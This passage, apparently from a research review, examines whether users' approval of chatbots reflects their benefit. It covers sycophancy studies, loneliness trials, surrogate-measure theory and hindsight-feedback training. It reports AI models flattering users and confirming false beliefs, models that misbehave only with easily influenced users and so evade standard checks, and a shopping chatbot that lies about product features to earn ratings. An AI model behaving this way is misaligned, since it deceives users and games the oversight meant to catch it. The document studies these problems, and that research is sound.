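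None of these experiments recorded what participants' friends told them. A direct test would have people take the same quarrel to a friend and to a chatbot, then score both conversations with the method that Cheng and colleagues used on the models. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claim that sycophantic AI gives worse advice than less sycophantic AI, but not the claim that people would have done better to ask a friend.

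Only the narrower claim matters to a developer, who is choosing between versions of an AI and can't supply a friend. Users' choices would push the developer toward the wrong version. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So users may be quite good at noticing the difference and still prefer the easier conversation.

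### Thumbs-up for conversations that could mislead

Experiments can't show how often this sort of thing happens in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, over one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- The conversation could give the user false beliefs about reality.
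- The user was handing over moral judgements, for example by asking whether a partner was a bad person.
- The user was handing over actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these. With moderate cases included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of the risks, compared with under 1% of those about software. The AI confirmed what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Users claimed, for example, that spies were following them or that they were prophets, and then built on the AI's confirmation.

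These figures describe risk rather than harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never return to tell Claude.

To find out whether users approved of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. So did those in which transcripts showed that users had taken up a false belief. But approval was well below average when transcripts showed that users had acted or judged against their own values, because the signs of this often included regret.

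The reversal matters more than the overall result because people give low ratings when they notice that something went wrong, and someone who still holds a false belief hasn't noticed a problem. This also limits how much OpenAI's promise to favour long-term satisfaction can achieve. Asking users later would reveal messages they came to regret, but it would still miss misleading essays if readers never found out they had been misled.

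The ratings are imperfect evidence. Each applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance may also be more generous raters. The classifiers also made mistakes, and some of the patterns they flagged are ambiguous in fiction. When Sharma and colleagues looked for users who treated the AI as an authority, their results included creative role-play in which people called it "Master", which is very little evidence of how those people make decisions.

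Developers don't have to train a model directly on users' approval. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit the risky behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. The share of risky answers hardly changed in either direction as the sets grew, though it should have risen if the preference model favoured them as users seemed to. Anthropic's training signal therefore seems less biased than raw thumbs-up data, but it doesn't correct the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the grading model sometimes scored near-identical answers differently, so the researchers warn that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

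Sharma and colleagues' second explanation for the high ratings is that they may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People regularly leave decisions to doctors, lawyers and well-read friends, often sensibly. On a desire theory of wellbeing, someone who wants to be told what to do gains something by being told. The researchers agree that deferring is not harmful in itself, but they think it becomes harmful when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their values.

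A thumbs-up could come from someone who is glad to have delegated a tedious message or from someone whom the AI has misled about their marriage. Researchers could separate many of these cases by asking the same people again a month later, when they know how things turned out, or by offering users a choice beforehand between a direct verdict and help thinking the problem through. If most users still chose the verdict after seeing the results of earlier ones, their desire to defer would look like a settled preference rather than a lapse.

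### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

In 2025, a few months after withdrawing a GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for. The statement rejects time spent as a goal but treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. The withdrawn update had stood out in testing partly for how often users returned, so return visits can't be good evidence that the next model is useful.

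The measure also remained important inside OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal gives employees a reason to prefer whichever version people return to most. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was training its models to be habit-forming, because a company can also attract users by making a better product. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals".

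Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their real interest. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. Endorsement on reflection is a better standard than approval because it allows for people who are happy to leave a task to the model. Meta's researchers, by contrast, say they optimise their characters for engagement.

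A written rule is evidence of what a company intends, but not of what its training produces. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and block a release over it even if A/B tests look good. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if OpenAI broke this promise, because they can't see the reward signals, their relative weights or the A/B results. Much of what the public knows about the decision to release the April update comes from employees who talked to reporters.

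Outsiders can check how a finished model behaves. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models took the user's side, and needed only access to the models to do it. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification prompts, so other researchers could apply them to conversations from other chatbots, including the public collection that Gupta and colleagues searched for fiction. A researcher could easily design a similar test for creative writing by submitting the same weak chapter many times, sometimes as their own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and checking whether the model praises it more when the user claims to have written it.

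Such tests work best when a model behaves the same way with every user. The models trained by Williams and colleagues behaved well with most users and often passed the standard checks, because their worst behaviour appeared only with people who seemed easy to influence. To catch a commercial model doing the same, testers would have to pose as a wide range of users, including lonely and credulous ones, and continue some conversations for weeks so that the model had time to infer what kind of user it was talking to.

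## Do people who enjoy talking to AI end up better off?

To find out how talking to a chatbot affects people, researchers have to follow ordinary users for long enough that pleasant conversations could make a difference to their lives. A tester who poses as a lonely user for weeks can learn how the chatbot behaves, but not how it would affect someone who is lonely. Several teams have followed ordinary users, almost always to study conversation rather than fiction. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some compared talking to an AI with talking to a different AI, some with people's usual lives, and some with talking to another person.

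### A month with a warmer or colder AI

The most detailed evidence comes from a four-week trial in which Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned British adults to warmer or colder versions of the same model, Llama. The warmer versions behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, describing feelings of their own or showing interest in the user. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a pattern of internal activity that goes with this behaviour, and added it while the model was writing to make it warmer or subtracted it to make it colder. Users could not easily undo this. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a chat, the steered model hardly changed, whereas models given only written instructions about their manner changed a lot.

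People were also randomly assigned a topic. Half discussed their own feelings and problems, and half debated British policy with an AI that argued for a proposal. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

| Measure | Warm versions minus cold ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Likeable (0–100) | +5.4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2 (may be chance) |
| Positive mood just after a conversation (0–100) | +2.5 |
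| Feeling that the AI understands me (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (may be chance) |

People enjoyed the warm versions more, but did not find them more helpful and were no healthier after a month of use. The two health scores combine questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing, which participants filled in before and after the month.

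If enjoyment is itself a benefit, people benefited a little from the warm versions, but the lift in their mood shrank over the month.

The warm versions' advantage in engagement also shrank. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. The rest came from people growing to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. Developers usually collect preference data after a single conversation. A developer who compared the versions that way would have found an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained after a month.

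Ratings and attachment both peaked at a moderately warm setting of 0.5, where 0 is the model's normal manner and 1 is the warmest version in the trial. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 leading models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, more than halfway to the setting that people found most appealing.

Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting somewhat colder than any in the trial to 89% at one somewhat warmer than any in the trial. People may have liked the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them more.

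Discussing their feelings with the AI left people in slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than debating policy did, by 0.06 standard deviations. This goes against the idea that talking about problems helps. The people who discussed their feelings found their conversations more engaging at first, but this difference faded, and over the month they rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. They still came to rely on it more.

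This does not show that the emotional conversations did harm, because they were compared with policy debates rather than with no AI. People who debated policy for a month had better emotional health than a separate group who talked to the AI only once, by about 0.09 standard deviations, while people who discussed their feelings were no different from that group. The emotional conversations therefore seem to have failed to help rather than done harm, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and those in the month-long study also had a month of regular paid activity that the others lacked. Only the comparisons within each study were randomised: a warm AI against a cold one, feelings against policy, and an AI that remembered earlier conversations against one that didn't.

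### Wanting the conversations more and liking them less

Over the month, liking and wanting moved in different directions for some people. For each participant, Kirk and colleagues fitted one trend line to the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and another to the weekly answers about feeling sad that the conversations were over. They then grouped people by whether each line rose or fell.

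| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the sorting ignored how quickly liking and wanting changed. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly went into the same group as someone who had become miserable. Also, liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so about 28% would have landed in this group if the two trends were unrelated. Fewer did because liking and wanting usually moved together.

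Wanting may also have risen because people were about to lose the AI, rather than because they had become dependent on it. Most of the increase came in the final week. Similarly, a reader can find the last volumes of a long series weaker than the early ones and still be sad to finish it.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence. For every 23 people who had a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more person ended up wanting the AI more while liking it less. The effect was the same size for discussing feelings instead of policy. When people who had both a warm AI and emotional conversations were compared with people who had neither, the difference was one in 11. The reported figures imply that roughly 27% of people who had both showed the pattern, compared with 18% of people who had neither. So warmth and emotional conversation, which are usual in companion apps,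 do make the pattern more common, although most people who had both did not show it.

One measure of attachment was whether people would stay to say goodbye to their AI for no extra pay. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and about 44% stayed instead of finishing at once. They had reported being much sadder that the conversations were over, averaging 66 out of 100 compared with 36 for those who left. People who had talked to the AI only once were less likely to stay, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomise that comparison either. Within the month-long trial, people stayed for the warm versions about as often as for the cold ones.

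### A month of AI or a month as usual

A trial can show whether talking to AI is better than not talking to it only if some participants talk to it less. In the largest such trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a group of French adults to talk to an AI of their choice about their personal lives at least once a day for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, which for some included using AI. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

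By the end of the study, the people who talked to an AI were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Fréget, Reshef and Senik's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) had given reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Daily conversations might help people make sense of their worries and strengthen their relationships, or they might encourage people to dwell on their worries and might replace some of their contact with others. The results were consistent with both of the harmful effects.

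The direction of these effects is clearer than their importance. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. If answers to a question about loneliness on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5, that is 0.15 of a point. An effect that small could matter across millions of users, but an individual user probably wouldn't notice it. A trial of this size can therefore establish that AI conversations make people lonelier even if the increase is very small.

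Participants seem to have enjoyed the conversations, but this is hard to establish. According to Osmonbekov, the people assigned to talk to AI rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. The ratings come from a single question in the trial's registered *Questionnaire*, scored from 0 (very unpleasant) to 10 (very pleasant), which applied only to people who had had personal conversations with an AI. In the control group, those people had started such conversations of their own accord, so the two sets of raters were selected differently and random assignment no longer makes their averages comparable. Osmonbekov also writes that people thought the conversations had gone better than they would have with a human, but the questionnaire has no question about that.

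Even if the chats were pleasant on average, loneliness may have risen mainly among people who found the daily task a nuisance, rather than among those who enjoyed the conversations most.

The instructions may also have contributed, since people were invited to talk about their feelings and concerns every day, whether or not anything was bothering them. Writing about the same things in a diary might have had the same effect. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may in some cases "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving a person slightly less inclined to call someone or go out. A trial would need a diary group to show how much of the effect is due to the AI.

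In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day group's, and they also saw more people in person. Among those who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

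Hardly any of these people had used AI as a companion before giving it up. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that someone who can't ask an AI for a recipe will sometimes ask a relative, and that such small exchanges keep people connected. In about 8% of the written answers, people in the two-week group described turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. In a further 9%, they mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, but in 42% they reported little or no change in their social lives.

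This explanation would apply to fiction too. A nightly serial could leave its reader lonelier by taking up the hour when they would have phoned a friend, even if nothing in it imitates a friend.

This evidence is weaker than the French trial's. The p-value for loneliness was 0.03, and participants knew how long they had to go without AI. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If contented people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, those who remained would look lonelier even if AI had no effect. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting their data for uneven dropout, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured. They also found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

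The trial included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 12% of users would not give it up for a month even for $500. Such people would not have qualified for the trial, though they are probably the most likely to get a great deal out of AI.

### A chatbot or another person

People often turn to a chatbot because nobody else is available, but sometimes they could have talked to a person. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* compared the two among 296 first-semester university students, who spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student they had not chosen, or keeping a journal. According to 404 Media, the researchers told the chatbot to listen actively and be a "friendly, positive, and supportive AI friend", and told the paired students to message each other however they liked.

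Judging by the number of messages, students who texted a chatbot were about as engaged as those who texted a person. Both groups sent eight to ten a day, and the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Yet UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, one of the researchers, thinks this is partly because people need to give support too, and with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back".

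Whether students kept up the routine after the study was more informative than how many messages they had sent. Those with a human partner were the most likely to continue, so people did tend to continue with what had helped. But chatbot users were also more likely to continue than students who kept journals, although neither group had become less lonely. The human partner was also a demanding comparison for the chatbot, because another new student may be looking for friends and can become one, which is more than most strangers could offer.

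*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. De Freitas had built a friendly chatbot and talked to it for 15 minutes a day, and Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes him as saying that it "would actually make us feel better". Reviews of companion apps suggested that other users had found the same. The published version (2026) describes an experiment in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than the other activities the researchers tried. In a further study, a companion reduced loneliness over a week.

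These findings are consistent with the student study if the relief is real but brief. The study's researchers accept that short conversations with a chatbot bring immediate benefits, and they set out to test whether those benefits build up. Someone who feels less lonely for half an hour each night has still gained something, even if a questionnaire about the past two weeks doesn't detect it.

Whether people benefit from talking to an AI may also depend on whether they wanted to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Among the 944 people in the main analysis, those who chose an AI and got one enjoyed the chat more than people who talked to a human did, and found their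 partner more empathetic. People who wanted a human but got an AI did not rate it above a human on either measure, although they were more satisfied. Another model scored the transcripts and rated the AI equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it.

The experiments provide weaker evidence for the value of choosing than the title suggests. They randomly assigned people to talk to a human or an AI, but they didn't randomly assign preferences, and people who preferred an AI already differed from those who preferred a human. For example, they expected a human to be much more judgemental than an AI, while those who preferred a human expected no difference. The people who preferred an AI might have enjoyed it just as much if nobody had offered them a choice.

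Of the people who had just talked to an AI, 70% said they would choose one over a stranger the next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Because partners were assigned at random, the conversation must have caused most of this difference.

Shi and colleagues found a similar shift over 28 days in a trial of 981 people that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran with OpenAI. This longer trial randomly assigned conversation topics and did not test the effect of choosing a partner. Everyone talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among people who discussed personal topics, the share who would take a personal issue to an AI rose from 32% to 43%, while the share who would take one to a human fell from 83% to 72%. Both shares barely changed among people who discussed impersonal topics.

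The change in preference does not show whether people who relied more on AI were better off. The change may be reasonable, since people in the five-minute chats found the AI more supportive than they had expected. But a return visit is partly a result of the previous visit, so it isn't independent evidence of whether that visit did any good.

### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

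Surveys of companion apps are in some ways closer to real life than these trials, because users chose the app and can talk to it as long as they like. The surveys are also much harder to interpret. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, an app where people design characters and talk to them. Users who had few friends and went to the app for virtual friends had a poor sense of wellbeing.

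The same pattern would appear if the app did nothing, or even if it helped. Suppose lonely people score 7 out of 10 for loneliness and everyone else scores 4. Only lonely people take up the app, and it lowers their loneliness by one point. In a survey, users would then score 6 and non-users 4, so the app would appear to have added two points of loneliness when it had removed one. This is called reverse causation, because loneliness, which looks like the effect of using the app, is the cause.

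Researchers can reduce the problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a year-long study of 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, who answered up to four surveys about their loneliness and their social use of chatbots. Researchers can then check whether lonely people later use chatbots more, and whether people who use chatbots more later become lonelier. As the article's title suggests, chatbot use may make loneliness worse.

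That is stronger evidence than a single survey, but the order of events does not show what caused them. A failing marriage might lead someone to start talking to a chatbot in March and make them lonelier by July, regardless of the chatbot's effect. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have had different experiences.

Reverse causation can affect a randomised trial as well. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reports that people in the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues tended to be lonelier the more they used ChatGPT. But the researchers randomised only what participants talked about and whether they typed or spoke. Participants chose how long to continue after the required five minutes, and lonely people may have continued for longer.

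Anthropic's study of 2,192 Claude users found almost no relation between how much people used Claude and their wellbeing. At face value, this is evidence against treating heavy use as a sign of either benefit or harm. It fits a finding by Zhao and colleagues that people who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day did not gain more from giving it up. But reverse causation can hide an effect. If Claude helps its users a little and unhappy people use it more, the two tendencies could cancel out.

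Anthropic found that people who used Claude deliberately tended to have higher wellbeing. Opening a chatbot for a definite purpose may do people more good than drifting into a conversation, or people whose lives are going well may find it easier to be deliberate about most things, including chatbots. If the first explanation is right, people who sit down to write a story with an AI may benefit more than those who keep generating chapters because the next one is a click away.

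### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Length | Alternative to the AI | Did users choose the AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | Four weeks | A colder AI | No | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | French adults | Four weeks | Life as usual | No | Lonelier and less satisfied with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | Regular ChatGPT users | Two weeks | Going without AI | Yes, mostly for work | Less lonely without AI |
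| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | New university students | Two weeks | Another student, or a journal | No | Less lonely only with another student |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults recruited online | Up to a week | A person, or other activities | No | Less lonely with AI |

Several of these results can all be true. Warm and cold AI may both have made Kirk and colleagues' participants slightly lonelier, and comparing the two would not have shown it. A person could also feel better after each evening's chat, as De Freitas and colleagues found, and still be lonelier at the end of the month because the chats had replaced a few dinners with friends.

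The choice of comparison matters just as much for fiction. The French trial would be a poor guide to how an AI serial affects a reader who would otherwise have spent the evening alone.

Study length is only loosely related to whether studies found benefit or harm. The benefits appear in the shortest studies and the clearest harm in one of the longest, which would make sense if relief wore off while the effects of spending less time with other people built up. But the studies also used different models, instructions and participants, and no study has followed the same group from early benefit to later harm.

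The harm may have arisen because Fréget and colleagues told people to talk to an AI every day, and those who turn to a chatbot only when they want one might do better. Zhao and colleagues' results make this less likely to be the full explanation, since their participants had all chosen to use ChatGPT and were still less lonely without it. Those who had held an account for longest benefited most from stopping. But Zhao and colleagues' participants had mainly chosen ChatGPT as a tool for getting things done, and people who deliberately choose an AI for company could fare differently.

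Averages may also hide people whose alternatives to talking to AI are much worse. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. That decline alone is weak evidence, because people are most likely to join such programmes when they feel especially lonely, and some would have felt better anyway. But an older person who lives alone and can't easily go out may have no dinner with friends for the chatbot to replace. A small rise in loneliness among French adults in general is a weak reason for that person to avoid half an hour of pleasant conversation.

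## What measurements would show benefit?

A developer can rarely wait a year to learn whether a new version of an AI storyteller is good for its readers. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that online platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Even a developer who cares only about benefit therefore needs a quick measure to stand in for it. Medical researchers have spent decades working out when such a substitute can be trusted.

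### When a proxy can replace an outcome

A drug's effect on survival can take years to appear, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead. This is an earlier result, such as tumour size or blood pressure, that they expect to predict how well patients will do.

The best-known failure of a surrogate measure involved irregular heartbeats. People who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die of heart problems, so encainide and flecainide, which suppressed the extra beats, seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave the drugs or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. The published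 summary, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), lists fainting, angina and heart failure as equally common in the two groups, so a trial that counted only those would also have missed the danger.

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate measure, and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse (*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*).

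In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that excludes such cases. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that a surrogate must predict the outcome and capture all of the treatment's effect on it. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of the outcome. With Y as the outcome, S as the surrogate and W as the treatment, this condition is P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S). The heart drugs must fail this test, because if extra beats had accounted for their whole effect on deaths, fewer extra beats would have meant fewer deaths.

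Few surrogates are likely to meet this criterion, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes as a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate can also be valid for one treatment and fail for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out. In fiction, enjoyment might be a good guide for choosing between two plots but a bad one for deciding how many cliffhangers to add. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 medical trials in which 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether it was valid.

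### A more enjoyable version that does harm

Suppose an app offers two versions of a serial. Half of each version's users are contented and half are troubled, and everyone rates their enjoyment and wellbeing out of 100. Version B raises everyone's enjoyment by 10 points more than version A does but lowers their wellbeing by 3, perhaps because its more exciting chapters keep people up later.

| Users | Enjoyment, version A | Wellbeing, version A | Enjoyment, version B | Wellbeing, version B |
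|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 80 | 70 | 90 | 67 |
| Troubled | 60 | 50 | 70 | 47 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 80 | 57 |

Among users of each version, those who enjoy the serial 20 points more also have wellbeing 20 points higher. Pooling the users of both versions still gives a correlation of 0.82 between enjoyment and wellbeing. But this correlation exists only because contented people enjoy the serial more, and a developer who picks the more enjoyed version makes every user worse off.

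Suppose wellbeing equals enjoyment minus 10 under version A and enjoyment minus 23 under version B. An enjoyment score of 80 then goes with a wellbeing score of 70 under version A and 57 under version B. Enjoyment therefore fails Prentice's criterion as a substitute measure of wellbeing, because we can't predict someone's wellbeing from their enjoyment without also knowing which version they used.

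The correlation of 0.82 comes from comparing people, whereas the developer has to choose between versions. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes how cancer researchers check both whether a surrogate predicts survival in individual patients and whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on survival. Time without a relapse met the standard for colon cancer treated after surgery, but tumour shrinkage did not for most advanced solid tumours. To do the same for fiction, researchers would need to measure enjoyment and wellbeing for many pairs of versions, because a single pair like A and B provides only one data point.

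The developer could measure wellbeing directly in this case. Scores within each version have a standard deviation of 10, so the 3-point loss is 0.3 standard deviations. A test with about 175 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting it. But real effects may be much smaller. Detecting a loss of 0.05 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 6,300 people per version, which is one reason developers prefer proxies.

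### Predicting later effects from early ones

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for combining several early results into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Economists first use data that contain both the early results and the long-term outcome to estimate how strongly each early result predicts that outcome. In the simplest version, they then measure a treatment's effect on each early result in a newer experiment, multiply each effect by the corresponding estimate, and add the products. For example, they could use a school trial's effects on maths and reading scores to predict its effect on graduation.

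They tested this on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of data. They treated the Riverside site as a new experiment, hiding its long-term results, and used three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later employment. The estimate from Riverside's first six quarters came close to the true nine-year effect. For average employment, it was also more precise than an estimate based on the long-term results, with a standard error 35% smaller.

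The method needs three assumptions. The treatment groups must be comparable, as they are after random assignment. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the early results, which is Prentice's criterion. And the early results must predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data. In the example of the two serials, an index that used enjoyment as the only early result would predict that version B raises wellbeing by 10 points, but version B actually lowers wellbeing by 3.

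Athey and colleagues also point out that researchers can't test Prentice's assumption when one dataset lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment. A company would be in this position if it ran A/B tests on enjoyment and separately surveyed users about enjoyment and wellbeing. Even with plenty of data, it couldn't tell if the assumption was wrong.

Early employment probably worked well as a predictor because it is so similar to later employment. The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues likewise found it hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome they wanted to predict. This suggests that a developer who cares about wellbeing after a year should measure wellbeing after a month, rather than look for a formula based on reading time. The early measurement could still be misleading if a serial relieves loneliness at first but takes the place of friends later.

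The same experts thought that few changes help a platform's figures in the short run but hurt them in the long run. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. But the experts named content quality as one of the exceptions. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality controls, such as those that demote clickbait. By most measures, these users were more active after one month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. A serial that fills up with contrived cliffhangers could likewise hold readers at first and lose them later. All these figures measure activity, so they show whether people stayed, not whether they benefited from staying.

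A proxy can also become less reliable when a company starts trying to raise it. One participant imagined a platform where engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. If the company responds by sending people a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement will rise, but the increase won't reliably predict higher engagement on day 60.

### Predicting who comes back within six hours

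Meta has tried to predict the results of A/B tests before any user sees the new model. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They had each candidate model reply in 4,832 fixed situations, scored the replies with the classifier, and compared the average scores with later engagement over seven days.

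The classifier did badly on its own. In a batch of eight later experiments it made 72 confident predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 had the wrong direction. All 31 came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers. As in the example of the two serials, a score learned from differences between conversations was unreliable for comparing models. Li and colleagues had already combined the score with other information, including which model was in the higher tier. Of the combined version's 75 confident predictions about the same experiments, 58 were right and none had the wrong direction. In the other 17 cases, the experiment found no clear effect.

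The better predictor predicts only engagement. Li and colleagues say the metric does not measure user welfare, because people may return within six hours whether or not the assistant helped them. Someone might return to an AI storyteller because they loved the last chapter, or because it contradicted earlier ones and they want it fixed. The researchers use the metric to choose which candidates to test in experiments, then use the results and human review to decide what to launch. Since the experiments they describe also measure engagement, any consideration of welfare has to come from the human reviewers.

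### Asking people again later

A delayed rating lets people judge a conversation after they have seen some of its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such ratings are better for training. Their main experiments used a shopping chatbot that could see product features the shopper could not. A shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask the chatbot about it. If training rewards the shopper's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, the chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. With hindsight feedback, the shopper gives a rating only after deciding what to buy and finding out whether it has 8K.

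A larger language model simulated the shoppers and outcomes used in training. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes need not be perfect, because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. In the simulations, training on immediate ratings raised shoppers' satisfaction while their outcomes got steadily worse.

The researchers then had 200 people each try one of two chatbots trained in these ways. They scored each person's choice from −1 (a product without the required feature) to 1 (the cheapest suitable product), with 0 for buying nothing.

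| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots were almost equally popular until people learned what they had bought. Immediate satisfaction correlated with the value of the choice among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but no correlation was detected among people who used the other one. So training a chatbot on a rating may make that rating less informative, even when people answer the same question.

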